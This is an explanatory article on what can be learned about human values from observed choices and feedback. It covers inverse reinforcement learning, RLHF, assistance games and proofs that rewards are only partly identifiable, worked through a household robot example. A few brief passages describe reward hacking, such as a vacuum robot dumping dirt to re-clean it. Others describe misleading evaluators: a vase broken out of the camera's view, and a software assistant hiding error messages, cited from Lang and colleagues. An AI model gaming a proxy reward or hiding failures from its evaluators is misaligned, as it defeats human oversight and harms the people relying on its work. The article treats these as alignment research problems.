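# Observability and value alignment: what can be learned about human values from what can be measured

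## What it means to infer values from observations

Value alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want. Nobody has a complete written list of what people want, so designers infer it from evidence such as people's choices, their ratings of results, and sensor recordings of what happened afterwards. Different wants can produce the same evidence. How much the evidence can reveal is partly a mathematical question, because one can often prove that no method could extract certain information from a given kind of data. The rest depends on how people and machines behave.

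*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) opens with Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that people who cannot effectively interfere with a running machine had better be sure of the purpose they put into it. It also repeats a textbook example in which a designer rewards a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt, and the robot earns the most reward by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again for as long as the battery lasts. The amount of dirt collected is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of what they want.

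### A robot, a floor and a vase

Researchers usually write such problems as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function, which gives each state or action a number for how much someone values it. The next state depends only on the current state and action.

A cleaning robot is in a living room with a vase on the dirty floor. The robot can clean fast, which takes one step and knocks the vase over one time in ten, or carefully, which takes two steps and never touches the vase. Its owner values a clean floor at 10 and a broken vase at −v, where v is unknown to the robot's maker.

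A trajectory is one course of events, such as a dirty floor, a fast clean, and a clean floor with the vase intact. Its return is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount on later ones. At a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a clean floor worth 10 now is worth 9 after one step and 8.1 after two. A policy is a rule that gives the robot's action in each state, or the probability of each action. Cleaning fast has an expected return of 9 − 0.09v, because the robot has a one-in-ten chance of breaking the vase and losing 0.9v. Cleaning carefully has a return of 8.1, so cleaning fast is better only when v is below 10. Regret is the value lost compared with the best policy under the true reward. It is 0.9 for a robot that cleans fast when v is 20, and also for one that cleans carefully when v is 0.

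### Learning from choices and judgements

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) does this calculation in reverse. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) states the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. For example, the owner (the demonstrator) might steer the robot by remote control for a few weeks, while an algorithm (the learner) searches for the value of v that would explain the steering.

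Dynamic discrete choice is a close relative of IRL in economics, and Rawat and Rust (2026) survey the two together in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. One of their examples shows why it is useful to infer people's preferences, even though copying their past behaviour is much easier. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, with little variation over the years, so past purchases alone are a poor guide to what buyers would do under a much lower tax. Economists who had estimated the buyers' preferences could compute a prediction. A robot that has to act in a room it has no record of faces the same problem.

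In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to people's judgements and train a policy to score well on it. In a simple form, an evaluator sees two trajectories and picks the better one. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) credits this form to work by Christiano and colleagues in 2017.

Both methods need an assumption about how values turn into choices, and people do not pick the best option every time. The usual assumption is that they are Boltzmann-rational: they choose better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of the option's scaled value. If Q(a) is the expected return from taking action a and acting well afterwards, then

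P(a) = exp(β·Q(a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(b)),

where the sum runs over all available actions b. For an evaluator who compares two trajectories with returns G₁ and G₂, this becomes

P(first over second) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G₁ − G₂))).

The number β sets how strongly a person's choices depend on value. When β is zero, the person picks at random, and when β is large, the person nearly always picks the best option. With β = 1, an owner who places no value on the vase (v = 0) steers fast on 71% of evenings, and an owner with v = 20 does so on 29%. A learner that has the right β can use the formula to calculate v from how often the owner steers fast. If the owner does so on half of the evenings, v is 10.

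Rawat and Rust derive the same formula from a person who never errs. Suppose that each evening every action carries a small extra benefit or cost that the owner feels but the learner cannot see, such as a headache or guests due at eight. The owner always takes the best action, counting these extras. If the extras are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed, bell-shaped distribution) with scale σ, then the share of evenings on which the owner takes each action follows the Boltzmann formula exactly, with β = 1/σ. The owner's choices look random only because the learner cannot see the extras. IRL researchers more often derive the formula by assuming that people have a direct preference for mixing their actions, which predicts the same choices.

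Lang and colleagues say that Boltzmann rationality is false in practice, but they use it as an optimistic simplification. Any mismatch between how people produce the data and how the learner assumes they do is called misspecification.

### Assistance games

IRL and RLHF treat the person as a source of data, while an assistance game treats the person as a player. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who introduced the model as cooperative IRL, begin with two problems with having a robot watch people and adopt their goals. First, a robot that detects its owner's desire for coffee should aim to get coffee for the owner, not for itself. Second, and less obviously, an owner who makes coffee efficiently while the robot watches is a poor teacher, because the robot never finds out where the spare coffee is.

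The game begins with a random draw of a starting state and a parameter θ, which fixes the reward function. Only the person sees θ, but both the person and the robot know the probabilities behind the draw. At each step, both observe the state, act, see what the other did and receive the same reward. The robot's belief is the probability it assigns to each θ given what it has seen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that there is an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the current state and this belief. Solving a partially observable MDP (POMDP), an MDP in which the decision-maker sees signals that depend on the state but not the state itself, is enough to find such a pair.

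Their office-supplies example shows how a person can benefit from teaching the robot. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A person whose θ is 0.51 would make two paperclips if she were working alone. A robot that expects people to act as if alone, and initially considers every θ equally likely, would then estimate θ at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, she loses 0.02 on her own two items, but a robot that understands the signal makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

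The meaning of an action depends on what the person would have done under every other θ. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) identifies this dependence on the person's entire policy as a distinctive feature of assistance games. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to several people with differing wishes, some of whom may gain by misleading the robot.

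### Too little data, or the wrong kind

A learner may fail to find v because it has too few evenings on record, or because nothing recorded on those evenings depends on v. In the second case, recording more evenings will not help. Econometricians have long made this distinction. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, discusses Tjalling Koopmans's 1949 proposal to reason as if one knew the whole probability distribution of the observations, which no finite sample supplies, and to ask what would still be uncertain. Manski writes that gathering more of the same kind of data cannot solve an identification problem. Only stronger assumptions or different kinds of data can ease it.

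Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, counts over two dozen terms for variants of identifiability. Here, a reward function is identifiable from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would determine it uniquely, perhaps up to differences that do not matter for the intended use. The ambiguity is the set of differences between reward functions that the data cannot reveal. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it in terms of the reward functions a learner could settle on even with infinite data.

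Some ambiguity about the reward function is harmless, and Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give a test for this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would produce, and g(R) be whatever one wants to compute from R, such as the best policy. Even with unlimited data, a learner may end up with any R′ for which f(R′) = f(R). If g(R′) = g(R) for every such R′, the learner can have the wrong reward function and still compute the right result. Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in *identification*, an entry in a dictionary of economics, likewise call a function of the unknown identifiable when it takes the same value across all the possibilities that the data cannot distinguish.

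### Two worlds with the same data

Now suppose the vase was in a cupboard during all those weeks of steering. The owner steered fast on about 71% of evenings, and would have done so whatever the vase was worth. Today the vase is back on the floor and the robot has to clean alone. Either v is 0 and the robot should clean fast, or v is 20 and it should clean carefully.

Any procedure that turns the record into an action, even one that tosses coins, has the same output distribution in both worlds, because the record has the same distribution in both. If the procedure picks the fast clean with probability q, it is right with probability q in the world where v is 0, and with probability at most 1 − q in the world where v is 20. These probabilities add up to at most one, so at least one of them is no more than a half, and in that world the procedure errs at least half the time. Ten thousand more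 evenings with the vase in the cupboard would not change the argument. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) gives this proof for a person's preferred action.

Statisticians have a more general version, which also measures the damage. Han (2021), in *Le Cam's two-point method*, states it as a lower bound on the expected loss in the worse of two worlds:

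worst expected loss ≥ (Δ/2) × (1 − TV).

Here Δ is the smallest total loss, added over both worlds, that any single action can incur. TV, the total variation distance between the two distributions of data, is 0 when they coincide and 1 when the data would always identify the true world. For the robot, Δ is 0.9 and TV is 0, so the expected regret in the worse world is at least 0.45. If the owner had steered with the vase on the floor (and with β = 1), the bound would fall to 0.26 after one evening, to about 0.08 after ten, and towards zero after that. The robot's only problem would then be a shortage of data. With the vase in the cupboard, the bound stays at 0.45 no matter how many evenings of data the robot has.

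Choosing by coin toss achieves the bound. Manski gives the formula for choosing between two actions to minimize the worst expected regret, and when the stakes are equal, as they are here, it assigns each action a probability of one half. The worst expected regret is then 0.45, compared with 0.9 for a robot that always picks the same action. A robot with a prior belief about v would not need the coin, because it would take whichever action looked better on average under that belief, but the belief would not have come from the record.

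Alpay and Alpay name the main ways around the argument: reliable declarations of preference, interventions, and justified restrictions on which worlds are possible. Someone could ask the owner, or put the vase on the floor for a week and see how the owner steers. The maker may also have good grounds to assume that people do not keep worthless vases in their cupboards, though an assumption picked for convenience would give an equally definite answer. A better set of actions also helps. If the robot could first lift the vase onto a shelf, for a return of 8.9 in either world, it would never lose more than 0.1, even with no information about v. Waiting is not always safe in this way. In Alpay and Alpay's own example, a choice about joining a community, postponing is another action that the person may or may not prefer.

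### Where the view is blocked

Real evidence about values falls short in three places, and each calls for different remedies.

A learner may observe every choice a person makes without observing the reasons. If a robot's owner steers it carefully, the owner may be protecting a vase, trying not to wake a child next door, or acting on a mistaken belief that the fast setting wears out the motor. Each explanation fits the owner's behavior, but they have different implications for what the robot should do once the child is awake.

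The record of behaviour may also be incomplete. Suppose v is 20 and the vase stood on the floor on half the evenings, but nobody logged which ones. The owner steered fast on 29% of the evenings when the vase was on the floor and 71% of the others, or half of all evenings. A learner that assumes the vase was always on the floor will conclude that v is 10, and that value will fit the observed frequency perfectly.

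The remaining gap is between the outcome and the person or instrument that reports on it. Suppose an evaluator compares two videos from a camera that shows only the floor. In the first, the robot cleaned fast and broke the vase behind the sofa; in the second, it cleaned carefully. With v at 20, the true returns are −9 and 8.1. An evaluator who assumes the vase survived estimates them at 9 and 8.1 and prefers the first video. Lang and colleagues center their analysis on a software assistant that can hide the error messages from a failed installation.

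The evidence on these gaps comes from proofs, experiments and field observations. A proof covers every possible learner, and limits proved for unlimited data also apply to finite data. But a proof holds only under its assumptions, and no theorem can establish that people are Boltzmann-rational, for example. In an experiment, researchers can set the true reward and compare it with what the learner inferred. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did this with a simulated robot on a grid. From an expert's demonstration, the robot learned little beyond where the highest reward lay. It estimated the reward better from a demonstration designed to teach, which passed through both high-reward spots. The experiment doesn't show how far this result applies to people, whose rewards nobody set.

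Field observations involve real people at a scale that no laboratory matches. Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps used inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) on 110 million trips to fit a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences, and that the model's recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. They believe this is the largest published application of IRL. The remaining regret is unknown because nobody knows the drivers' true reward functions.

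## What theory says fully observed choices reveal

Suppose the learner sees every state the robot was in and every action the owner chose for it. The learner also knows how actions lead from one state to the next, how the owner discounts the future, and the formula that turns value into choices. The record is long enough for its frequencies to match the owner's choice probabilities exactly. Only the reward function is unknown, and one person's behaviour in one environment still does not determine it. An exact formula gives the size of the remaining ambiguity.

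### Behaviour without errors

A person who always acts optimally reveals the least about their values. Ng and Russell found in 2000 that many reward functions explain optimal behaviour, including one that is zero everywhere, since every action is then equally good. Excluding that function does not help much, because the same behaviour is also optimal if the person's chosen action in each state earns a reward of 1, or 1,000, and every other action earns 0. To choose among the candidates, Ng and Russell used a linear program that finds the reward under which the person's actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin. But people have no particular reason to hold the values with the widest margin.

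In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described potential shaping, a family of reward changes that leave optimal behaviour the same. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.9 and Φ is 10 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere, the robot receives a bonus of 9 for entering the kitchen and a penalty of 10 for leaving it. If it leaves one step later, discounting reduces the penalty to 9, and the two cancel. Over a whole trajectory, all the added terms cancel except −Φ at the starting state, which no policy can influence, so the ranking of policies stays the same in every environment. Doubling every reward also preserves optimal behaviour, so even when a person never errs, shaping doesn't account for all the ambiguity about their rewards.

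### Behaviour with errors of a known kind

Noisy choices reveal more than perfect ones, because their frequencies depend on how much better one option is than another. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows exactly how much more they reveal.

Write λ for 1/β, so that a larger λ means noisier choices. Let V(s) be the value of being in state s, including the small hidden extras that the owner expects to gain by choosing well each evening. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of where it leads:

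Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)].

The Boltzmann formula then takes the form π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ), where V(s) = λ ln Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ) makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(s,a) = λ ln π(a|s) − γ E[V(s′)] + V(s).

V is the only unknown on the right-hand side, and Cao and colleagues proved that the learner can put any function v in its place. If we define the reward by the formula with v in it, then r(s,a) + γ E[v(s′)] equals λ ln π(a|s) + v(s). Substituting this into the expression for V gives back v(s), because the probabilities sum to one, so v is a consistent set of values for that reward. When γ is below one, that set is unique, and the policy it implies is the π that the learner started from.

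With a single state the freedom does no harm. Suppose the owner picks one action on 80% of evenings and another on 20%, and λ is 1. The two rewards are ln 0.8 + (1 − γ)v and ln 0.2 + (1 − γ)v. Changing v moves both by the same amount, so the gap between them is always ln 4, or about 1.39. (A learner that did not know λ would have only the ratio of the gap to λ.)

With two states, the choice of v can change what the owner seems to value. The robot's battery is now either charged or low. Each evening the owner sends the robot to clean, which leaves the battery low, or to the dock, which leaves it charged. The owner cleans on 80% of evenings when the battery is charged and docks on 80% of evenings when it is low. Here are the rewards for two choices of v, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1.

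| Battery and action | Share of evenings | Reward A (v is 0 in both states) | Reward B (v is 2 when charged, 0 when low) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charged, clean | 80% | −0.22 | 1.78 |
| Charged, dock | 20% | −1.61 | −1.41 |
| Low, dock | 80% | −0.22 | −2.02 |
| Low, clean | 20% | −1.61 | −1.61 |

Under reward A, the owner likes docking a robot with a low battery for its own sake and gains nothing from having it charged the next day. Under reward B, the owner would rather have the robot clean that evening, but docks it because a charged robot is worth 2 more the next day, or 1.8 after discounting. Both owners behave identically as long as the charger works.

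### Counting what is missing

Observed choices don't uniquely determine the rewards because there are more rewards than independent choice probabilities. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |S| × |A| rewards to find. The choice probabilities in each state sum to one, so only |S|(|A| − 1) of them are independent. This leaves |S| numbers undetermined, which are the values v. In the robot's case, there are four rewards, two independent frequencies and two free values.

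Econometricians knew of this shortfall long before Cao and colleagues derived their formula. Rawat and Rust trace it through papers from Hotz and Miller in 1993 to Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. Economists usually anchor the rewards by assuming they already know the reward for one action in each state. That supplies the |S| missing numbers, and the choice probabilities then determine all the other rewards.

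Rawat and Rust call this assumption far from innocuous, and the robot example shows why. Suppose an analyst sets the reward for docking at zero in both states. The formula then gives cleaning a reward of 2.63 when the battery is charged and −0.14 when it is low, and these numbers reproduce the 80% and 20%. If the charger then breaks, a robot with a low battery stays low whatever it does. Tonight's choice no longer affects tomorrow's battery level, so the owner chooses on tonight's reward alone. The analyst predicts docking on 53% of evenings, but an owner with reward A would dock on 80% of them and an owner with reward B on 40%. The analyst could not have told from the original record which prediction was right, because all three rewards fit it equally well.

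Some anchors are better justified. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of serialised fiction readers in which Lee and colleagues use the option to quit as the anchor. A reader who abandons a series gets nothing more from it, so there is a reason beyond convenience to set the value of quitting to zero.

Another common restriction is that rewards depend only on the state, not on the action. Cao and colleagues give a necessary and sufficient condition for a record to be consistent with this restriction, and this owner's record does not meet it. If only the battery level mattered, one level would be worth more than the other, and the owner would steer towards it from both states. Instead, the owner tends to run down a charged battery and charge a low one. Unlike the anchor, this restriction can be contradicted by the data, though a record that meets the condition does not prove the restriction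 true.

### Watching the same person elsewhere

The analyst's prediction failed when the charger broke, but watching the owner for long enough afterward would have revealed the difference in reward between docking and cleaning. If the owner docks on 40% of those evenings, a charged battery must have been worth 2 more than a low one. Only reward B, and versions of it with the same constant added throughout, would then fit the owner's choices.

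Cao and colleagues prove this in general for two people, or one person in two situations, with the same reward function. Each environment on its own leaves a free function, v in one and ṽ in the other, and the true reward has to fit both. Hidden ambiguity survives only if some adjustment w in the first environment has exactly the same effect on the reward as some adjustment w̃ in the second:

w(s) − γ E[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃ Ẽ[w̃(s′)] for every state and action,

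where the marks denote the second environment's discount factor and transition probabilities. If every solution has at least one of w and w̃ constant across states, the two records together determine the reward up to a constant. No amount of behaviour can reveal the constant, because adding the same number to every reward changes no choice.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this condition into one that a computer can check. Each action has a matrix I − γT in each environment, where I is the identity matrix and T holds the transition probabilities. The matrices for the two environments go side by side, and the resulting blocks for all the actions are stacked into one large matrix. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank of this matrix, the number of linearly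 independent rows, is 2|S| − 1. For the working charger and the broken one (with docking leaving a charged battery charged in both), there are two states and the rank is 3, so the reward is identifiable up to a constant.

Observing people with two different discount factors in the same environment can also distinguish between rewards. A second owner with the same tastes who ignores the future would dock a low robot on 80% of evenings if reward A is right and on 40% if reward B is. Rolland and colleagues show that this method works only if the actions lead to sufficiently different states. Specifically, no function of the state, apart from a constant, can have the same expected value after every action in every state. Cao and colleagues' condition for recovering a state-only reward from a single person is the same.

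A deadline also helps identify the reward. If the owner is about to move out and leave the robot behind, a charged battery is worthless on the last evening, so the choice that evening depends only on the immediate reward. Cao and colleagues extend a 2021 result of this kind by Kim and colleagues. If the reward stays the same from step to step and the learner knows what the final state is worth, the change in behaviour as the end approaches can identify the reward up to a constant. The environment must also let the person reach every state and vary how long they spend in each, and the learner needs many records of the approach to the end rather than one long record.

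These results assume unlimited data, so a condition may hold and still be of little use in practice. Suppose the second charger fails one time in a hundred instead of being broken. The rank is still 3, but an owner with reward B would now dock a robot with a low battery on 79.85% of evenings, compared with 80% for an owner with reward A. That difference would take around 270,000 low-battery evenings to reach two standard errors. Cao and colleagues note more generally that when the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated frequencies can become large errors in the reward.

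In their simulations, Rolland and colleagues found that random differences between environments are usually enough to satisfy the rank condition. It held in all 100 trials with randomly generated transitions, 18 states and five actions, and for two versions of a 100-cell grid that differed in how likely moves were to go astray.

In more structured environments, the reward can be impossible to identify however many observers there are. Rolland and colleagues prove that this is always so when part of the state changes independently of anyone's actions. Street noise outside the owner's flat is an example. The owner may hate it or not notice it, but no action changes the noise tonight or tomorrow, so the owner's choices can't reveal which is true. Not knowing is harmless while nobody can affect the noise, but it becomes serious when someone gives the robot an arm that can shut the window.

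### Ranking the kinds of evidence

Skalse and colleagues compare choices with other sources of evidence by asking which pairs of reward functions each source leaves indistinguishable. One source is less ambiguous than another if it separates every pair that the other does, and some more. Anything computed from a source inherits all of its ambiguity. The table gives part of the resulting order for unlimited data from a fixed environment, with the most informative source first.

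| Source | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments of any length | Rewards for transitions that cannot happen |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | A constant added to every return, how each return is spread over the steps, and rewards for transitions out of reach |
| Noisy choices | Any potential shaping, and any reallocation of reward among an action's possible next states that keeps the average |
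| Optimal choices | Any change that keeps the same best actions |

In both comparison rows the evaluator follows the Boltzmann formula with a known β. The learner can invert it, with P as the probability of preferring the first trajectory:

G₁ − G₂ = (1/β) ln(P/(1 − P)).

If evaluators prefer one trajectory to another 80% of the time and β is 1, the returns differ by ln 4. With unlimited comparisons, the learner knows every such difference, so it knows the returns up to a single additive constant. But the returns do not show how much reward each step earned. Any potential shaping that has the same Φ at every starting state changes all the returns by the same amount, so comparing trajectories cannot detect it. Comparing fragments of different lengths removes this ambiguity too. For example, comparing a single step with an empty fragment, whose return is zero by definition, measures the reward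 for that step.

As with choices, errors in comparisons are informative. An evaluator who always picks the better trajectory reveals the order of the returns but not how far apart they are. Skalse and colleagues caution that the advantage of noisy comparisons depends on the noise following the Boltzmann formula exactly and on the learner seeing each pair many times. An evaluator whose errors follow some other rule might reveal no more than the order.

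### Why equal-length segments fall short

However, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proves that comparisons of trajectory segments can fail to identify even the best policy. Its three cases all assume, as is usual, that evaluators judge a segment by the sum of its rewards and that the two segments compared have equal length.

Even error-free rankings of outcomes may not reveal which action is better. Suppose a robot can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of a win and a loss of 10. The gamble is better if the win is worth 11, and the safe action is better if the win is worth 9. In both cases, an evaluator who makes no errors ranks the win above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above the loss. This agrees with what Skalse and colleagues found about comparisons that reveal only order.

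Tasks that can end sooner or later also cause trouble, even with noisy evaluators. Suppose each step on the way to the dock has a reward of −1, so that the best route is the shortest. If the learner mistakenly adds 2 to every reward, each step has a reward of 1 and the best plan is never to arrive. Comparing two-step segments can't reveal the mistake, because it adds 4 to the return of each segment and leaves the difference unchanged. This only appears to conflict with Skalse and colleagues, because comparing whole trajectories of different lengths does reveal it. Trajectories that reach the dock in three and five steps have returns of −3 and −5 under the true reward, but 3 and 5 under the shifted one, which reverses their order. Knox and colleagues report that the problem arose dramatically in their own experiments, and they suspect that it partly explains why researchers so often force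 every task to run for a fixed time.

In the last case, the learner sees comparisons between one-step segments and does not know the discount factor. Discounting has no effect within a single step, so the comparisons contain no information about the discount factor, though the best policy may depend on it. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming the discount factor is known.

Knox and colleagues propose that evaluators compare regret rather than summed reward. Regret here means how far the actions in a segment fall short of the best ones available. In one of their examples, one segment shows a car speeding towards a brick wall it has not yet hit, and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher sum of rewards, but most people would presumably prefer the second. If evaluators do compare regret, the segments with no regret reveal the optimal actions,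 and unlimited comparisons identify the set of optimal policies in all three cases. Regret also predicted people's judgements better than summed reward did in preferences the researchers collected on a simulated delivery task.

The account requires evaluators who can recognise a good decision. As the order above implies, judgements of decisions also leave the same ambiguity about the reward as choices do, because regret depends on the reward only through how much worse each action is than the best one, and potential shaping doesn't change that difference. These judgements are a sound basis for acting well in the environment where the evaluators observed the decisions, but a weaker one for acting elsewhere.

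### When the leftover ambiguity matters

According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a wrong reward can be good enough for imitating a person but not for understanding what the person wants.

The ambiguity of noisy choices is harmless if the environment stays the same. Every reward that fits the owner's record gives the same best policy, which is to clean whenever the battery is charged and dock whenever it is low. The owner followed this policy only 80% of the time, but the robot can follow it every evening, so inferring the reward works better than copying the owner. This holds even though the robot cannot determine whether the owner likes docking. Skalse and colleagues find that most sources are good enough for finding the best policy in an unchanged environment. The notable exception is error-free comparisons when outcomes are uncertain,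 as in the gamble.

When the environment changes, whether rewards that differ by shaping still predict the same behaviour depends on whether the shaping attaches to outcomes or to actions. This reconciles Ng, Harada and Russell's result that their shaping preserves optimal policies in every environment with Rawat and Rust's warning that rewards which differ by shaping can predict different behaviour once the transitions change. Reward B includes a penalty of 1.8, absent from reward A, for docking with a low battery. If the penalty is for ending up with a full battery, it disappears when the charger breaks, and the owner still docks on 80% of evenings. If it is for the act of docking, it remains, and the owner docks on 40%. While the charger worked, docking and a full battery always came together, so the record cannot show which of them the penalty is for.

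Skalse and colleagues show that if rewards may depend on the next state, choices in one environment guarantee nothing about the value of actions whose transition probabilities are different in another. For any such action in a given state, and any number, some reward fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives the action that expected value in the new environment. This result does not apply to the recovery from two environments, because Cao and colleagues assume that a reward depends only on the state and action. Under that assumption, the owner must feel the same about an evening of docking whether or not the charger works. Comparisons of whole trajectories carry over better to new environments. A learner that knows the return of every possible trajectory, up to a constant, can plan for an environment in which the same trajectories occur with different probabilities, but not for trajectories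 that were impossible before.

Predicting behaviour in a new environment also usually requires less than full recovery of the reward. Rolland and colleagues show that observing two people in different environments is enough for a third environment exactly when watching someone act there would not narrow the reward any further. They tested this on a grid of 400 states with wind that blows from a random direction and that no action affects. The reward was not identifiable, as follows from their theorem on variables that actions cannot affect. But after four simulated experts had acted under four different wind patterns, further experts added no information, and the recovered reward gave the best policy under a new pattern. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, also with 400 states, the rank was 552 instead of the 799 needed for identification. Even so, records from two levels of economic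 volatility (0.02 and 0.04) were enough to predict behaviour at a level of 0.6. When the researchers restricted the reward to a weighted sum of three accounting quantities, the algorithm recovered the weights exactly. The experts in these tests were optimal by construction, so the results confirm the algebra but don't show how well it applies to people.

Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 test by Fu and colleagues that involved a larger change. Two algorithms learned from recordings of a simulated four-legged ant, and the researchers then disabled two of its legs. The algorithm whose learned reward had absorbed the old dynamics failed completely. The other kept a shaping term separate from the reward, and the ant it trained developed a new crawling gait. The proof behind this second method covers only deterministic environments with state-only rewards, and the robot owner's case already falls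 outside those conditions.

### Choosing among the rewards that remain

Sometimes the robot has to act in the new environment anyway. The charger is broken, the battery is low, the owner is away, and the robot must dock or clean. Let d be the unknown amount by which a charged battery was worth more than a low one while the charger worked. If rewards again depend only on the state and action, then according to the formula, docking tonight is better than cleaning by 1.39 − 0.9d.

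A cautious designer might minimise the worst expected regret, as the coin toss did for the vase. The worst-case return can't guide the choice, because the record leaves a constant undetermined, and that constant can make any return arbitrarily low. The constant cancels in regret. However, if d can take any value, minimising the worst expected regret doesn't help the designer choose either. A large enough d makes the regret from docking arbitrarily large, a sufficiently negative d does the same for cleaning, and mixing the two does not avoid the problem.

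The robust choice becomes useful once someone can defend a range for d, which the original record does not supply. If a charged battery is worth at least as much as a low one, and at most 3 more, then always docking could lose up to 1.31 per evening and always cleaning up to 1.39. Docking with probability 51% cuts the worst expected loss to 0.67. If the upper limit is 1.5 instead, docking is better for every d in the range, so the robot loses nothing by not knowing d.

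Briefly observing the owner in the new environment can narrow the range of plausible values for d. Suppose the owner had lived with the broken charger for 30 evenings before going away and docked the robot on 12 of them. A 95% confidence interval for d would then run from about 1.2 to 2.8. Over that range, the robust policy is to dock on 22% of evenings, and its worst expected loss is about 0.25 per evening.

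## What theory says when a person's reasoning and beliefs are hidden

The calculations for the broken charger used the Boltzmann formula to infer rewards from the owner's choices. If nobody knows how the owner gets from wants to actions, the learner has to infer both the owner's reasoning and the reward from a single record of behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that such a record alone does not rule out any reward.

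### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains everything about how the person reasons, including biases and mistakes. A pair fits the record if p(R) is the policy the person follows. They assume the learner knows that policy perfectly for every state, so the result is not due to a shortage of data.

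Suppose the robot's owner always steers carefully when the vase is on the floor and fast when it is in the cupboard. A sensible owner would do this if they valued a clean floor at 10 and a broken vase at −20 and picked the action with the highest return. So would a contrary owner who has the opposite values and picks the action with the lowest return. A habitual owner who cares about neither might steer this way whatever the rewards were.

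| Owner | Returns with vase on floor (fast, careful) | Returns with vase in cupboard (fast, careful) | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible, picks the highest | 7.2, 8.1 | 9, 8.1 | Careful, then fast |
| Contrary, picks the lowest | −7.2, −8.1 | −9, −8.1 | Careful, then fast |
| Habitual, ignores returns | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Careful, then fast |

The habitual planner would fit the record just as well with any other reward function, because it produces the same policy from all of them. This alone proves that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The contrary owner also has a counterpart in the Boltzmann formula, where changing the sign of both β and every Q leaves exp(β·Q) the same. A learner that takes β to be positive has therefore already assumed that the person tends to choose actions with higher Q.

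These differences matter a great deal when a robot has to act alone. Suppose it can clean fast, clean carefully, or smash the vase and leave the floor dirty. With the vase on the floor, these are worth 7.2, 8.1 and −20 to the sensible owner, and −7.2, −8.1 and 20 to the contrary one. Whatever the robot does, its regrets under the two reward functions add up to 28.1, so at least one regret is 14.05 or more. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. For any policy, some reward function makes the regret at least half the worst possible regret.

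### Why more environments and simpler explanations do not help

Watching the owner with a broken charger helped only because the learner knew how the owner planned. Without that knowledge, it can't distinguish the sensible owner, who maximises a reward, from the contrary one, who minimises its negative, because the two behave the same way in any environment. It also can't rule out the habitual owner, because that owner can have a habit for the new environment too.

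Preferring the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists often do, does not rule out the contrary and habitual owners. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this preference favours the wrong accounts when simplicity is measured by Kolmogorov complexity, a standard measure defined as the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Running the planner on the reward produces the person's policy, so no account can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. The habitual owner is close to this minimum, because its program is the policy plus a few lines that ignore the reward. Another nearly minimal account has a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward of 1 for doing whatever the person does. Turning the true account into its contrary version takes little more than two minus signs, so the two are almost equally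 simple.

The true account is probably longer, because it also contains information about where the person goes wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a study by Ariely and colleagues in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of those people would need to include how strong the effect was and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them. This part of the case is a conjecture, because proving it would require a formal definition of a reasonable account, and finding that definition would largely solve the problem.

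Program length depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the true account is the shortest. The result therefore applies only to languages in which operations such as adding a minus sign are short. Counting running time as well does not help the true account, since the habitual planner runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three extreme accounts. But one could still meet that requirement by treating the person as habitual in some states and as a greedy planner in others, and adjusting the split.

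### Assumptions that restore inference

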